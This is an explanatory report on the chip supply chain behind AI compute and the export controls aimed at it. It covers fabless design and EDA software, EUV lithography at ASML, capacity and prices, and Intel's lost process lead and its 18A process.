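# Export controls and the chip supply chain: ASML, Intel, AMD and the compute available for AI

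## How is an AI chip made, and who supplies each step?

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and know-how may leave a country, and who may receive them. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such rules to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, and to the machines that make those chips, to limit what China can buy or build. The Netherlands and Japan, home to several of the machine makers, have added their own controls, partly because the United States urged them to.

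These rules are meant to restrict compute, the processing capacity available to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, chiefly multiplying very large tables of numbers. No country makes an accelerator alone. Typically an American firm designs it with American software, a Taiwanese factory uses a Dutch machine to print it on a disc of Japanese silicon, and a Korean firm supplies the memory that sits beside it. Governments have a chance to stop the product or a tool each time it crosses a border.

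### Design

In testimony to a US House committee, Oxman (2026) divided chips broadly into logic chips, which calculate, and memory chips, which store data. An accelerator is a logic chip, but it is of little use without fast memory next to it.

Most companies that design accelerators do not make them. These companies are called fabless because they have no fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. They send their designs to a foundry, a company (or a division of one) that makes chips for other firms. The largest fabless company is Nvidia, an American firm whose graphics processors, or GPUs, became the standard hardware for AI. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026), a survey of the industry by Taiwan's representative in Singapore, reports that Nvidia took 57% of the revenue of the ten largest fabless firms in 2025. Broadcom and Qualcomm took 11% each and AMD 10%. Six of the ten are American,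 and together they took about 92%.

AMD (Advanced Micro Devices) is an American company that designs processors for PCs and servers. It also designs the Instinct accelerators, which compete with Nvidia's. AMD owned fabs until 2009, when it spun them off as the company now called GlobalFoundries.

The 57% share is based on Nvidia revenue of $205.7 billion, but Tung also gives the research firm Gartner's preliminary figure for Nvidia's semiconductor sales that year, which is $125.7 billion. Even the lower figure is more than three times the sales of any other fabless firm. The 2025 ranking omits HiSilicon, the design arm of the Chinese company Huawei, which was eighth in a separate ranking for 2024, with $4.8 billion. It also excludes companies that design accelerators mainly for their own data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates accelerator sales, tracks six designers: Nvidia,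 AMD, Google, Amazon and two Chinese companies, Huawei and Cambricon.

Tung puts the American share of all chip design at about 69% in 2024, with Taiwan at 17% and China at 12%. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025) gives a lower American share, 51%, from a briefing that drew on the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group. The figures probably differ because the sources define design differently. A total that includes memory makers, which design chips for their own fabs, gives more weight to Korea.

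A logic chip is built from billions of switches called transistors, too many for engineers to place by hand. Engineers describe in code what the chip should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the description into a physical layout and checks it against the foundry's manufacturing rules. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the combined market share of Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA at over 85%. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA is based in the US but has a German parent.

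Every advanced chip depends on design software, but the industry that supplies it is small. Its revenue was about $5.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to *ESD Alliance Reports Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.5 Billion in Revenue* (2026) from SEMI, the trade association of the chip manufacturing and design supply chain. The software also ties a design to a particular factory. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most advanced accelerators, works with all three suppliers to certify design workflows for its processes, according to ABI Research. A designer that changes foundries has to redo much of the layout.

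### Masks, wafers and chemicals

The finished layout goes to a mask shop. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, roughly like a stencil. An advanced chip needs dozens of them. TSMC, Samsung and Intel make most of their own advanced masks. Independent suppliers include Photronics in the United States and Dai Nippon Printing and Tekscend in Japan.

A chip starts as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure crystalline silicon, 300 millimetres across for advanced products. A fab makes many copies of the same chip on one wafer, and each copy is called a die. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Sumco, lead the wafer market alongside Taiwan's GlobalWafers. Japan is even stronger in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern from the mask. According to Tung, four Japanese suppliers (JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm) have about three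 quarters of the market for high-end resists and a near-monopoly in resists for the most advanced lithography. Chipmakers spent $73.2 billion on materials of all kinds in 2025, according to SEMI (2026).

### Inside the fab

Fabrication consists of one cycle of steps, which the fab repeats for layer after layer:

1. Deposition: a machine grows or sprays a thin film of conducting or insulating material onto the wafer.
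2. Lithography: another machine coats the film with photoresist, and a scanner projects the mask's pattern onto it with light. A developer then washes away part of the resist and leaves the pattern standing.
3. Etching: plasma or liquid chemicals remove the film wherever the resist does not protect it.
4. Implantation, on some layers: a beam of ions drives other elements into the silicon to change how well it conducts.
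5. Polishing and inspection: the fab flattens the surface so that the next layer will lie true, and measures the result before going on.

The first rounds build the transistors, and later rounds add many levels of copper wiring to connect them. An advanced wafer goes through hundreds of steps and typically spends about three months in the fab. Because an early mistake ruins everything built above it, fabs inspect wafers throughout the process.

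Lithography determines how fine a chip's pattern can be. ASML, a Dutch company, makes lithography scanners but not chips. It is the only company that makes scanners using extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips economically. American and Japanese firms supply most of the other machines. The shares below, from Tung, are of the ten largest suppliers' combined revenue ($35.1 billion) in the third quarter of 2025, so they slightly overstate each firm's share of the whole market.

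| Company | Country | Main machines | Share of top-ten revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography | 25.1% |
| Applied Materials | United States | Deposition, implantation, polishing | 19.4% |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition | 15.2% |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Resist coating and developing, etching, deposition | 12.2% |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and measurement | 9.2% |
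| Advantest | Japan | Chip testers | 5.1% |
| Naura | China | Etching, deposition | 4.4% |

The United States had 43.7% of this revenue, the Netherlands 27.7% and Japan 24.1%. Revenue shares are a poor guide to bargaining power because a fab cannot use an etcher in place of a scanner. A supplier with a quarter of total revenue can still have a complete monopoly on one indispensable machine. This also applies, to a lesser degree, to KLA, which has 9% of the revenue but few serious rivals in some types of inspection.

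The main buyers of chipmaking equipment are in different countries from the suppliers. SEAJ (2026), the Japanese equipment makers' association, recorded worldwide equipment sales of $135.1 billion in 2025. China bought $49.3 billion of that, more than a third, ahead of Taiwan with $31.5 billion and South Korea with $25.8 billion. Controls on machines therefore affect the suppliers' largest market. China's share fell to about 30% in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures reproduced by Tung, as AI pushed up spending elsewhere. Worldwide sales reached $40.5 billion in the second quarter, 23% more than a year earlier, according to SEMI (2026).

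### The companies that run the fabs

TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) makes chips only for other firms. It had 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). South Korea's Samsung came second with 5.9%. China's SMIC had 5.4%, Taiwan's UMC 3.9% and the American GlobalFoundries 3.2%. TSMC's share was 56.4% three years earlier, according to Tung's table, and demand for AI chips explains a good part of the rise. TrendForce found that orders for AI server chips had kept TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines fully booked.

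Labels such as "2 nm" refer to nodes, which are generations of manufacturing process. A smaller number means a newer generation that generally fits more transistors into the same area. The number once corresponded to a dimension on the chip, but it no longer measures any part of the chip, and two companies' "2 nm" processes can differ in density and speed.

Intel, an American company, long led this race. It designs processors for PCs and servers and makes most of them in its own fabs, which makes it an integrated device manufacturer. Since 2021 it has also tried to win outside customers as a foundry, but its foundry business is still too small to rank among the ten largest. It has regained some ground in process technology. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both brought 2 nm products to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. However,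 these were a PC processor and a phone chip, and they do not show that either company could make large accelerators in volume.

Larger dies have a lower yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, because they are more likely to contain a defect caused by dust or a tiny process error. In the simplest model, with *D* defects per square centimetre and a die of *A* square centimetres, the yield is *e*^(−*DA*). At a density of 0.1, a phone chip of 1 square centimetre yields about 90%. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator introduced in 2022, measures about 8 square centimetres and would yield only 45% on the same process. Designers partly compensate by including spare circuits. Nvidia builds 144 processing blocks into the H100 die and sells the main version with 132 switched on, so many dies with a defect can still be sold. Even so, a slightly higher defect density at a foundry reduces the yield of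 accelerators far more than that of phone chips.

### Testing, memory and packaging

After the wafer leaves the fab, a tester touches fine probes to each die to find which ones work, and a saw cuts the dies apart. For an ordinary chip, the remaining steps are cheap and routine. The die goes into a protective package with electrical contacts, often at a specialist contractor in Asia. According to Tung, Taiwan's ASE earned 44.6% of the revenue of the ten largest such contractors in 2024, followed by Amkor of the United States with 15.2% and JCET of China with 12.0%. Chinese firms together earned more than a quarter, a far stronger position than they hold in design or equipment.

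An accelerator takes more work to make, mainly because of its memory. Its arithmetic units process numbers faster than ordinary memory can deliver them, so they would be idle much of the time. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the delay by stacking memory dies, connecting them with vertical wires and placing the stack a few millimetres from the processor. Only three companies make it in quantity. Counterpoint Research (2026) put South Korea's SK Hynix at 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and America's Micron at 18%.

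Samsung may already have overtaken SK Hynix in HBM sales. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter, against $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Bernstein inferred this from Korean regional export statistics, which are weaker evidence than company accounts. Either way, Korean firms supply more than four fifths of the market.

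HBM is a form of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and is made on the same production lines. Jishnu and Ansari (2026) explained in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* that each line a manufacturer switches to HBM leaves less memory for PCs and servers. S&P Global (2026) reported that analysts expected SK Hynix's average price for conventional DRAM to rise by 265% in 2026.

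TSMC joins the processor and memory using CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". It places the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on a base layer with very dense wiring, and mounts the assembly on a circuit board the size of a large coaster. A scanner can expose only about 8.6 square centimetres at a time, which limits the size of a die, so Nvidia's later accelerators use CoWoS to join two large dies that work as one.

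CoWoS packaging has been in short supply since 2023, and for much of that time it has limited accelerator output as much as fab capacity has. TrendForce, whose analysis Tung reprints, expected the shortage to ease slightly by 2027 as TSMC expands its CoWoS capacity by more than 60% and customers move some orders to other suppliers. Amkor and the Taiwanese contractor SPIL have taken some of these orders, and Intel offers a rival technique called EMIB. TrendForce also found that Nvidia had reserved packaging, memory and materials early, while Google was slower to secure critical components and could not make as many chips as it wanted.

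### From package to data centre

After a final test, manufacturers mount the accelerators on boards and build these into racks with processors, networking and power equipment. *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026), an article from the American chip industry's trade association, reports that an AI rack contains more than 4,500 packaged chips. Most of them are simple parts that regulate power or carry signals, and many come from older fabs. According to LaRocca, chips make up over 95% of the rack's value and more than half of all capital spending on AI data centres.

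American companies are also the main buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI found that Google had the most, largely in TPUs, the accelerators it designs itself.

American firms made 53.4% of worldwide chip sales in 2025, their highest share since 1984, according to LaRocca. That figure is based on where companies are headquartered, so an Nvidia GPU made in Taiwan counts as an American chip. The United States can therefore lead the industry by sales while depending on factories abroad for its most valuable products.

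### Export licences

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular controlled item to a particular recipient, often for a stated use. The exporter applies before shipping, and the authority can approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for chips and chipmaking machines, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy help review applications. In the Netherlands, the minister responsible for foreign trade decides, and a customs office, the CDIU, handles the paperwork. European Union law sets a common list of controlled goods, but each member state grants or refuses its own licences. Most items on such lists are dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Missiles, radar and drones all contain chips, and a cluster of accelerators that trains a chatbot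 can also simulate a nuclear explosion or sort through intercepted messages. A lithography machine has no direct military use, but a fab that owns one can make chips for any of these purposes, and the fab's government may not let outsiders check which.

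## Why does ASML alone make the most advanced lithography machines?

ASML sells the only EUV scanners on the market because no other company was still developing them for sale when they became reliable enough for factories, around 2018. The work had taken about two decades, and American national laboratories and the largest chipmakers had done or paid for parts of it. By then ASML's two Japanese rivals had given up on EUV, and ASML had bought the one American company that might have competed.

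### What limits the resolution

Engineers describe the finest pattern that a scanner can print by its half-pitch. In a row of identical lines and gaps, the pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. The half-pitch is half of that, or the width of one line. The smallest half-pitch that one exposure can print is roughly:

half-pitch = *k*₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

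The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer. It equals *n* sin *θ*, where *θ* is half the angle of the cone and *n* is the refractive index of the medium between the optics and the wafer. Fine details on the mask scatter light at wide angles, so optics that collect a wider cone reproduce finer details. The factor *k*₁ covers everything else, including the design of the mask, the angle of the illumination and the quality of the photoresist. It cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure of dense lines. The table uses 0.3, which is difficult but achievable.

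| | Immersion DUV | EUV | High-NA EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 193 nm | 13.5 nm | 13.5 nm |
| Numerical aperture | 1.35 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Half-pitch at *k*₁ = 0.3 | 43 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm |
| Largest area per exposure | 26 × 33 mm | 26 × 33 mm | 26 × 16.5 mm |

ASML's own ratings for the three types are close to these results, at 38, 13 and 8 nm.

In air, the NA cannot exceed 1. Immersion scanners reach 1.35 because the water between lens and wafer has a refractive index of 1.44. Nobody found a practical fluid that would raise the NA much further, so printing finer lines in one exposure required a shorter wavelength. The tightest wiring has a half-pitch of about 20 nm in TSMC's 7 nm process and about 14 nm in its 5 nm process. Both are too fine for one immersion exposure, but an ordinary EUV machine can print either in one.

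A larger NA also reduces the depth of focus, which is the range of heights over which the image stays sharp. Depth of focus shrinks with the square of the NA, so ordinary EUV has about 2.8 times as much as High-NA EUV. Fabs that use High-NA EUV therefore need flatter wafers and thinner resist.

### Multi-patterning

Fabs can also print lines finer than the formula allows by building one layer in several passes. This technique, called multi-patterning, has two main forms.

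In the simpler form, designers split the pattern between two masks, each carrying every other line. The fab prints and etches the first mask's lines on the wafer, then coats the wafer again and prints the second mask's lines in the gaps.

The other form is self-aligned double patterning. The fab prints coarse lines and deposits a thin film over them. It then etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line, and removes the original lines. Two thin walls remain where there was one line, so the half-pitch falls from 43 nm to about 21 nm. Repeating the procedure reduces it to about 11 nm, which is finer than an ordinary EUV machine can print in one exposure. However, this produces only long parallel lines, and the fab needs at least one more mask to cut them into a circuit.

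Multi-patterning has three main costs:

- Steps. Every pass adds deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement. A fab therefore needs more machines for the same number of wafers, and each wafer takes longer to finish.
- Alignment errors. If two exposures each land within 2 nm of their target, and the errors are independent, the typical error between them is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 nm. That is 14% of a 20 nm gap. Self-alignment avoids this error between neighbouring lines, but the cuts still have to land in the right place.
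- Yield. Suppose that multi-patterning adds 100 steps and that each ruins 0.1% of the dies. Only about 90% of the dies that would otherwise have worked then survive.

A country without EUV can still make some advanced chips, but at a higher cost and with a lower yield, and the disadvantage grows with each node. TSMC's original 7 nm process, which entered volume production in 2018, used only DUV, and TSMC added EUV to a later version in 2019. ASML (2026) told investors in July that memory makers were also increasingly replacing multi-patterning with single-exposure EUV because it was more cost-effective. ASML has an interest in saying so, but the memory makers' orders support the claim.

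### Inside an EUV machine

An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine is about the size of a bus. It has to generate light that barely occurs naturally on Earth and carry it to the wafer without losing all of it.

The light comes from droplets of molten tin, each about a third as wide as a human hair. A generator shoots about 50,000 of them a second into a vacuum chamber, where a carbon dioxide laser hits each one twice. The first, weaker pulse flattens the droplet into a disc, and the second turns the disc into a plasma at several hundred thousand degrees. The plasma emits light at a wavelength of 13.5 nm. A curved mirror collects the light, and a flow of hydrogen keeps tin from building up on it. The German company Trumpf makes the laser, which has an average power of tens of kilowatts. Cymer, ASML's unit in San Diego, develops the whole light source.

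Air and glass both absorb EUV, so the light travels through a near-vacuum and is focused by mirrors instead of the lenses used in a DUV scanner. Ordinary mirrors would not reflect EUV, so Zeiss, the German optics company, coats each mirror with at least 40 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers. The layers are a few nanometres thick and spaced so that their weak reflections add up. Each mirror still reflects only about 70% of the light, so about 2% remains after eleven reflections (0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02), which is why the source has to be so powerful. Irregularities in a mirror would scatter the light and blur the image. Zeiss says that if one of its EUV mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre tall.

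The mask is also a mirror, and its surface carries an absorbing pattern four times the size of the image on the wafer. A magnetically driven stage sweeps the mask through a narrow strip of light while a second stage carries the wafer the opposite way at a quarter of the speed. Successive layers must line up to within about a nanometre. To save time, the machine measures one wafer while it exposes another. The NXE:3800E, the current standard model, processes 230 wafers an hour, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. That leaves about 16 seconds for each wafer, which typically needs around a hundred exposures.

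High-NA machines have the same kind of light source as earlier EUV machines but larger mirrors. The wider cone of light would strike the mask at angles where its pattern casts shadows and its mirror coating reflects poorly. Zeiss and ASML solved this with optics that shrink the pattern four times in one direction and eight times in the other. Since the masks have stayed the same size, each exposure covers only half the usual area, about 4.3 square centimetres. Nvidia's H100, at about 8 square centimetres, would not fit. A designer of large accelerators would have to join two exposures almost perfectly or divide the processor into smaller dies.

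Customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High-NA machines by the end of 2025, according to ASML, though much of that was development work. Intel now uses High-NA in making some of its PC processors. Chipmakers can instead use multi-patterning on an ordinary (low-NA) EUV machine, so demand for High-NA depends on which method costs less per layer.

### How Intel and AMD helped to pay for EUV

Researchers in Japan and the United States began printing with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in the 1980s. Most of the American work took place at the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and it nearly ended when federal funding ran out in 1996. The following year Intel, AMD and Motorola founded a consortium, EUV LLC, to pay for it. The members committed about $250 million. Micron, Infineon and IBM joined later. Three of the laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley,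 did most of the research, and the consortium obtained rights to the results.

None of the founders built lithography machines, so they needed a manufacturer. Nikon and Canon of Japan and the much younger ASML dominated the market, while the main American maker, Silicon Valley Group (SVG), was small. Intel wanted the strongest suppliers, whatever their nationality. Members of Congress objected to giving foreign rivals the results of research at publicly funded laboratories, and in the 1990s they were most concerned about Japan.

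The Department of Energy agreed to ASML's participation in 1999. In return, ASML promised to set up a factory and a research centre in the United States and to buy 55% of the components for machines it sold there from American suppliers. No Japanese company joined. In 2001, after a US national security review, ASML bought SVG and gained a plant in Connecticut that now makes parts of its EUV machines.

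Nikon and Canon dropped out only partly because they were excluded from the consortium. Japan had its own EUV programme, and Nikon built a full-size experimental scanner in the late 2000s. But by then both companies were losing the DUV business that would have had to pay for further development. ASML had moved faster to immersion, and its scanners processed more wafers an hour. Canon never sold an immersion scanner and invested in another technique, nanoimprint. Nikon still sells immersion scanners, but it did not develop a commercial EUV machine because the cost was enormous and the date of the first profitable sale kept slipping.

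ASML's EUV machines fell behind schedule too. The company delivered two prototypes to research centres in 2006, when chipmakers hoped to use EUV in production within a few years. The main obstacle was the light source, which produced only a small fraction of the power a fab would need.

In 2012 ASML asked its customers to share the cost of its research. Intel agreed to buy 15% of the company for about €2.5 billion and to contribute €829 million to research. TSMC bought 5% and Samsung 3%, and each added €276 million for research. The shares came without ordinary voting rights, so Intel could not decide who received machines. About two thirds of Intel's research money was for machines to handle 450 mm wafers rather than for EUV, and the industry later abandoned that larger wafer format. Intel sold its shares over the following years.

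In the same year, ASML announced that it would buy Cymer for about €1.95 billion, and it completed the purchase in 2013. Cymer had supplied lasers for DUV scanners and was struggling to raise the power of its EUV source. Owning Cymer let ASML put more money and engineers into the problem. In 2017 ASML's engineers demonstrated a 250-watt source, the level chipmakers wanted for volume production.

AMD got little direct return from helping to fund the early development of EUV. It no longer had fabs when the first chips made with EUV went on sale in 2019, so it benefits from the technology only as a customer of foundries.

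### Sales, output and prices

ASML's sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported net income of €4.96 billion and a gross margin of 57.5%. The company expected full-year sales of €44 billion to €45 billion, compared with €32.7 billion in 2025. It sold 17 EUV systems in the quarter, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordot döntött az ASML 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026).

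EUV machines made up 48 of the 327 lithography systems ASML sold in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*. Those 48 brought in €11.6 billion, nearly half of all revenue from systems, according to the newsletter chippub. Four of them were High-NA. In 2024, ASML sold 44 EUV machines, including two High-NA.

In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 low-NA machines that year and planned to raise that capacity by 30% for 2027, to about 85. It was studying a further 30% increase for 2028. If that increase is measured from the 2027 figure, capacity would reach about 110, two and a half times the 2025 output. ASML planned the same percentage increases for immersion DUV machines, from a base of about 130.

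heise online's *Lithography systems* gives a price of €170 million to €200 million for an ordinary EUV machine and around €350 million for High-NA. The lower range appears to be out of date. If four High-NA machines brought in €1.4 billion in 2025, the other 44 averaged about €230 million each. The same calculation for 2024 gives about €180 million. ASML's finance chief attributed the higher average to the newer model, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, since most low-NA machines sold in 2025 were NXE:3800Es. Prices may rise again. Hsiao (2026), in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint*, reported that ASML planned increases across its equipment despite resistance from TSMC, its largest customer.

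ASML's order backlog stood at €38.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to ASML (2026), after customers placed €13.2 billion of orders in the last quarter. Chippub puts the EUV part at €25.5 billion. The whole backlog equalled about 19 months of machine sales at the 2025 rate. ASML no longer publishes its order intake every quarter, but in July it told investors that the backlog was still growing and that orders for low-NA machines nearly filled its 2027 capacity.

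### What limits output

ASML designs and assembles its machines, making some key modules itself and buying the other parts from thousands of suppliers. Its production can grow only as fast as that of its slowest critical supplier. Zeiss, the sole supplier of the optics, is probably the hardest to speed up, because making and measuring the mirrors takes many months and depends on equipment that Zeiss largely had to develop itself. ASML owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the optics and lends Zeiss money to expand. longform.social, a commentary on ASML's accounts, reports that these loans reached €1.9 billion at the end of 2025, up from €1.4 billion a year earlier. ASML's own buildings limit production less, as Hsiao reported that the company expected to achieve its planned increases without new cleanrooms.

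Faster machines also add capacity. The NXE:3800E processes 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for its predecessor, so 65 of the new machines can do the work of about 93 old ones. ASML can also speed up machines already in fabs, and its sales of service and upgrades reached €3.29 billion in the third quarter, according to Nordqvist. The next model should process 260 wafers an hour. ASML has also demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, which it expects to allow about 330 an hour by 2031, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*. These are rated speeds, and fabs often run slower because difficult layers need a longer exposure.

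ASML said in October that its planned capacity would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. The estimate depends on customers' forecasts, and buyers who fear a shortage tend to ask for more than they will need. Nordqvist noted that the forecasts could change before delivery. Still, some customers were already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030, and ASML was looking for ways to go beyond the second 30% increase.

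One EUV machine can supply the exposures for roughly three million H100-sized dies a year, before losses to defects. This assumes that the machine averages half its rated speed over the year, or about a million wafer passes, and that a 3 nm wafer needs 20 EUV layers. That is enough for about 50,000 wafers, each with some 60 dies. The actual number depends heavily on the process and on the rest of the fab. But even if the estimate is several times too high, a country could support a large AI programme with a handful of EUV machines, and an export control that let a few through would lose much of its effect.

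### What an entrant would have to reproduce

A new competitor would need a light source that fires tens of thousands of times a second for months, mirrors accurate to a fraction of a nanometre, and stages that move heavy parts quickly and stop them precisely. It would also need software to correct for the heat and vibration these parts cause. Each part is very difficult to build, and they all have to work together. A laboratory can produce EUV light, but building a machine that a fab can run around the clock is much harder.

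An entrant would also need products that ASML does not make. EUV requires its own photoresists, flawless mask blanks, protective films for the masks and tools that inspect masks with EUV light. Japanese companies lead in most of these, and they developed their products around ASML's machines. Buying from them would save an entrant years, but an entrant cut off from them by export controls would have to copy their products too.

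A competitor would not close the gap quickly with money alone. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025. It needed about 13 years to get from the 2006 prototypes to chips on sale, with help from Zeiss, Trumpf, imec (a Belgian research centre) and every leading chipmaker. Its engineers still learn from machines in customers' fabs, where they find faults that no laboratory test would reveal. Customers have little reason to risk a fab worth tens of billions on an unproven scanner while ASML keeps delivering.

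This last obstacle applies to commercial entrants, but a government that cannot buy from ASML might accept a machine that prints 20 wafers an hour, breaks down often and loses money. State-backed groups in China are working towards an EUV machine on those terms, and ASML's commercial lead matters less to them than access to optics and other parts.

### Rival techniques

The most developed alternative is nanoimprint, and Canon began selling nanoimprint machines for advanced chips in October 2023. The machine presses a template into liquid resist and hardens the resist with ultraviolet light. Because it doesn't project an image, the wavelength does not limit the resolution. Canon specifies a minimum line width of 14 nm, about what the tightest layers of a 5 nm chip require. The machine should cost far less than an EUV scanner and use far less power.

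In nanoimprint lithography, the template touches the wafer, so a particle caught under it can damage it, and the damaged template then prints the same defect on every die that follows. Contact also makes it harder to align one layer with the next. Canon has reported about 100 wafers an hour for a cluster of four printing stations, less than half the rated speed of ASML's NXE:3800E. The technique is better suited to memory, where spare cells can replace faulty ones, and the memory maker Kioxia has tested it for years. Nanoimprint is not yet a substitute for EUV in making large accelerators, which are unusually sensitive to defects.

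Electron beams can draw lines finer than 10 nm without a mask, and mask shops rely on them. They are slow because they write the pattern point by point. A modern mask writer with hundreds of thousands of beams takes hours to write one mask, while an EUV scanner exposes a whole wafer in seconds. The Dutch company Mapper tried to make a multi-beam machine fast enough for wafers and went bankrupt in 2018. ASML bought its patents and hired many of its engineers.

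Other groups want to generate the light with a particle accelerator. The American company xLight is developing such a source for EUV, and in December 2025 the US Commerce Department announced up to $150 million in support for it. The source would feed scanners like ASML's, so xLight would be a potential supplier to ASML and a competitor mainly to Cymer. Substrate, another American start-up, would compete with ASML more directly. It uses an accelerator to produce X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength than EUV, and plans to build the whole lithography machine and run its own fabs. In October 2025 it published images of printed features about 12 nm wide, comparable to what one EUV exposure can achieve. The images showed test patterns, not working chips, and did not show how many wafers an hour the machine could print or how many of the dies would work.

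## What does Intel make, and can it rival TSMC?

Intel makes processors for PCs and servers, and is the only American company that develops leading-edge processes for logic chips and runs them in its own fabs. Since 2021 it has also tried to become a foundry. By December 2026 it had an advanced process in volume production and had signed an outside customer for an improved version. But Intel's own products still accounted for about 95% of its foundry revenue, and the foundry business was losing about $2 billion a quarter.

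### How Intel lost its lead

Intel's main products are central processing units (CPUs), general-purpose chips that run a computer's programs. *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) reported sales of $8.1 billion for its PC division and $7.3 billion for its data centre division, whose sales grew 78% in a year. Intel sells few accelerators, but AI data centres also need CPUs to feed the accelerators and to run the software that AI agents use. In *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026), an executive at one of Intel's partners said that agents were creating a need for one CPU per GPU.

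For decades Intel gained from designing and making its own chips. Its designers and process engineers could adapt their work to each other's, and profits from PC processors paid for the next manufacturing process. Intel began making chips with fin-shaped transistors in 2011, about three years before its rivals. But when a new process was late, so was every product designed for it, and Intel had no other factory ready to make them.

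Intel planned its 10 nm process for 2016 but did not produce it in volume until 2019. It had aimed to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area as its previous process did, without EUV. The tightest wiring had a half-pitch of 18 nm, so Intel had to repeat self-aligned double patterning, and it introduced new materials at the same time. Yields stayed low for years. TSMC took smaller steps and had a 7 nm process of similar density in volume production in 2018.

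Intel was also late to use EUV, although it had put more money into the technology than any other chipmaker. In the mid-2010s it judged, reasonably at the time, that the machines were not ready, and it planned to introduce them one generation later. That generation was also delayed, and Intel announced in July 2020 that yields were about a year behind target. Its first processors made with EUV went on sale in December 2023, four years after TSMC's customers began selling theirs.

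By then TSMC was also making advanced wafers in far greater numbers, because it had orders from Apple, AMD, Nvidia and many others. A fab that processes more wafers finds the causes of defects faster and can spread its fixed costs over more chips. Intel's chief executive Pat Gelsinger concluded in 2021 that Intel needed other companies' orders as well as its own. He promised five new processes in four years, but Intel dropped one of them, 20A, before production and had TSMC make the main dies of some PC processors. Gelsinger left in December 2024. His successor, Lip-Bu Tan, cut costs heavily, and Intel's workforce fell from 101,400 to 82,300 in the year to June 2026, according to Intel (2026). About 3,000 of those jobs left with Altera, a subsidiary in which Intel had sold a majority stake.

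### The 18A process

Intel's most advanced process in volume production is 18A, which competes with TSMC's 2 nm. 18A introduced a new type of transistor and a new way to power it.

A transistor has a channel that carries current and a gate that switches the current on and off. In the older design, the channel is an upright fin and the gate covers three of its sides. In 18A, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal ribbons, and the gate surrounds each one. This "gate-all-around" design, which Intel calls RibbonFET, leaks less current when the transistor is off, so the transistor can be smaller or run at a lower voltage. TSMC and Samsung also use gate-all-around transistors at 2 nm.

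In most chips, the power wires share the space above the transistors with the signal wires. In 18A, the fab builds the transistors and signal wires, turns the wafer over, grinds away most of the silicon and builds the power wires on the back. Intel calls this PowerVia. It leaves more room for the signal wires and allows thicker power wires, which have less resistance.

Resistance matters a great deal in an accelerator. A chip that draws 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts needs a current of 1,250 amperes. If its wiring has a resistance of 40 millionths of an ohm, it loses 0.05 volts (1,250 × 0.00004), or about 6% of the supply. However, delivering power from the back adds manufacturing steps, and transistors with wiring on both sides shed heat less easily. TSMC's first 2 nm process delivers power from the front, but the company plans to move it to the back in a later process, A16.

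Intel has disclosed little about 18A's yield. In September 2024, Gelsinger put the defect density below 0.4 per square centimetre. Tan said in November 2026 that the yield was "now at 70%", but Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, noted that he did not say what the figure measured. If he meant the share of working dies among Intel's newest laptop processors, whose main die measures about 1.1 square centimetres, the simple yield model implies about 0.32 defects per square centimetre. At that density, a die the size of Nvidia's H100 would yield less than 10%. Spare circuits would make many of the defective dies usable, and the true defect density may be lower, since a manufacturer rejects some dies for being slow rather than broken. Still, a defect density that is adequate for laptop processors could make the yield of large accelerators far too low.

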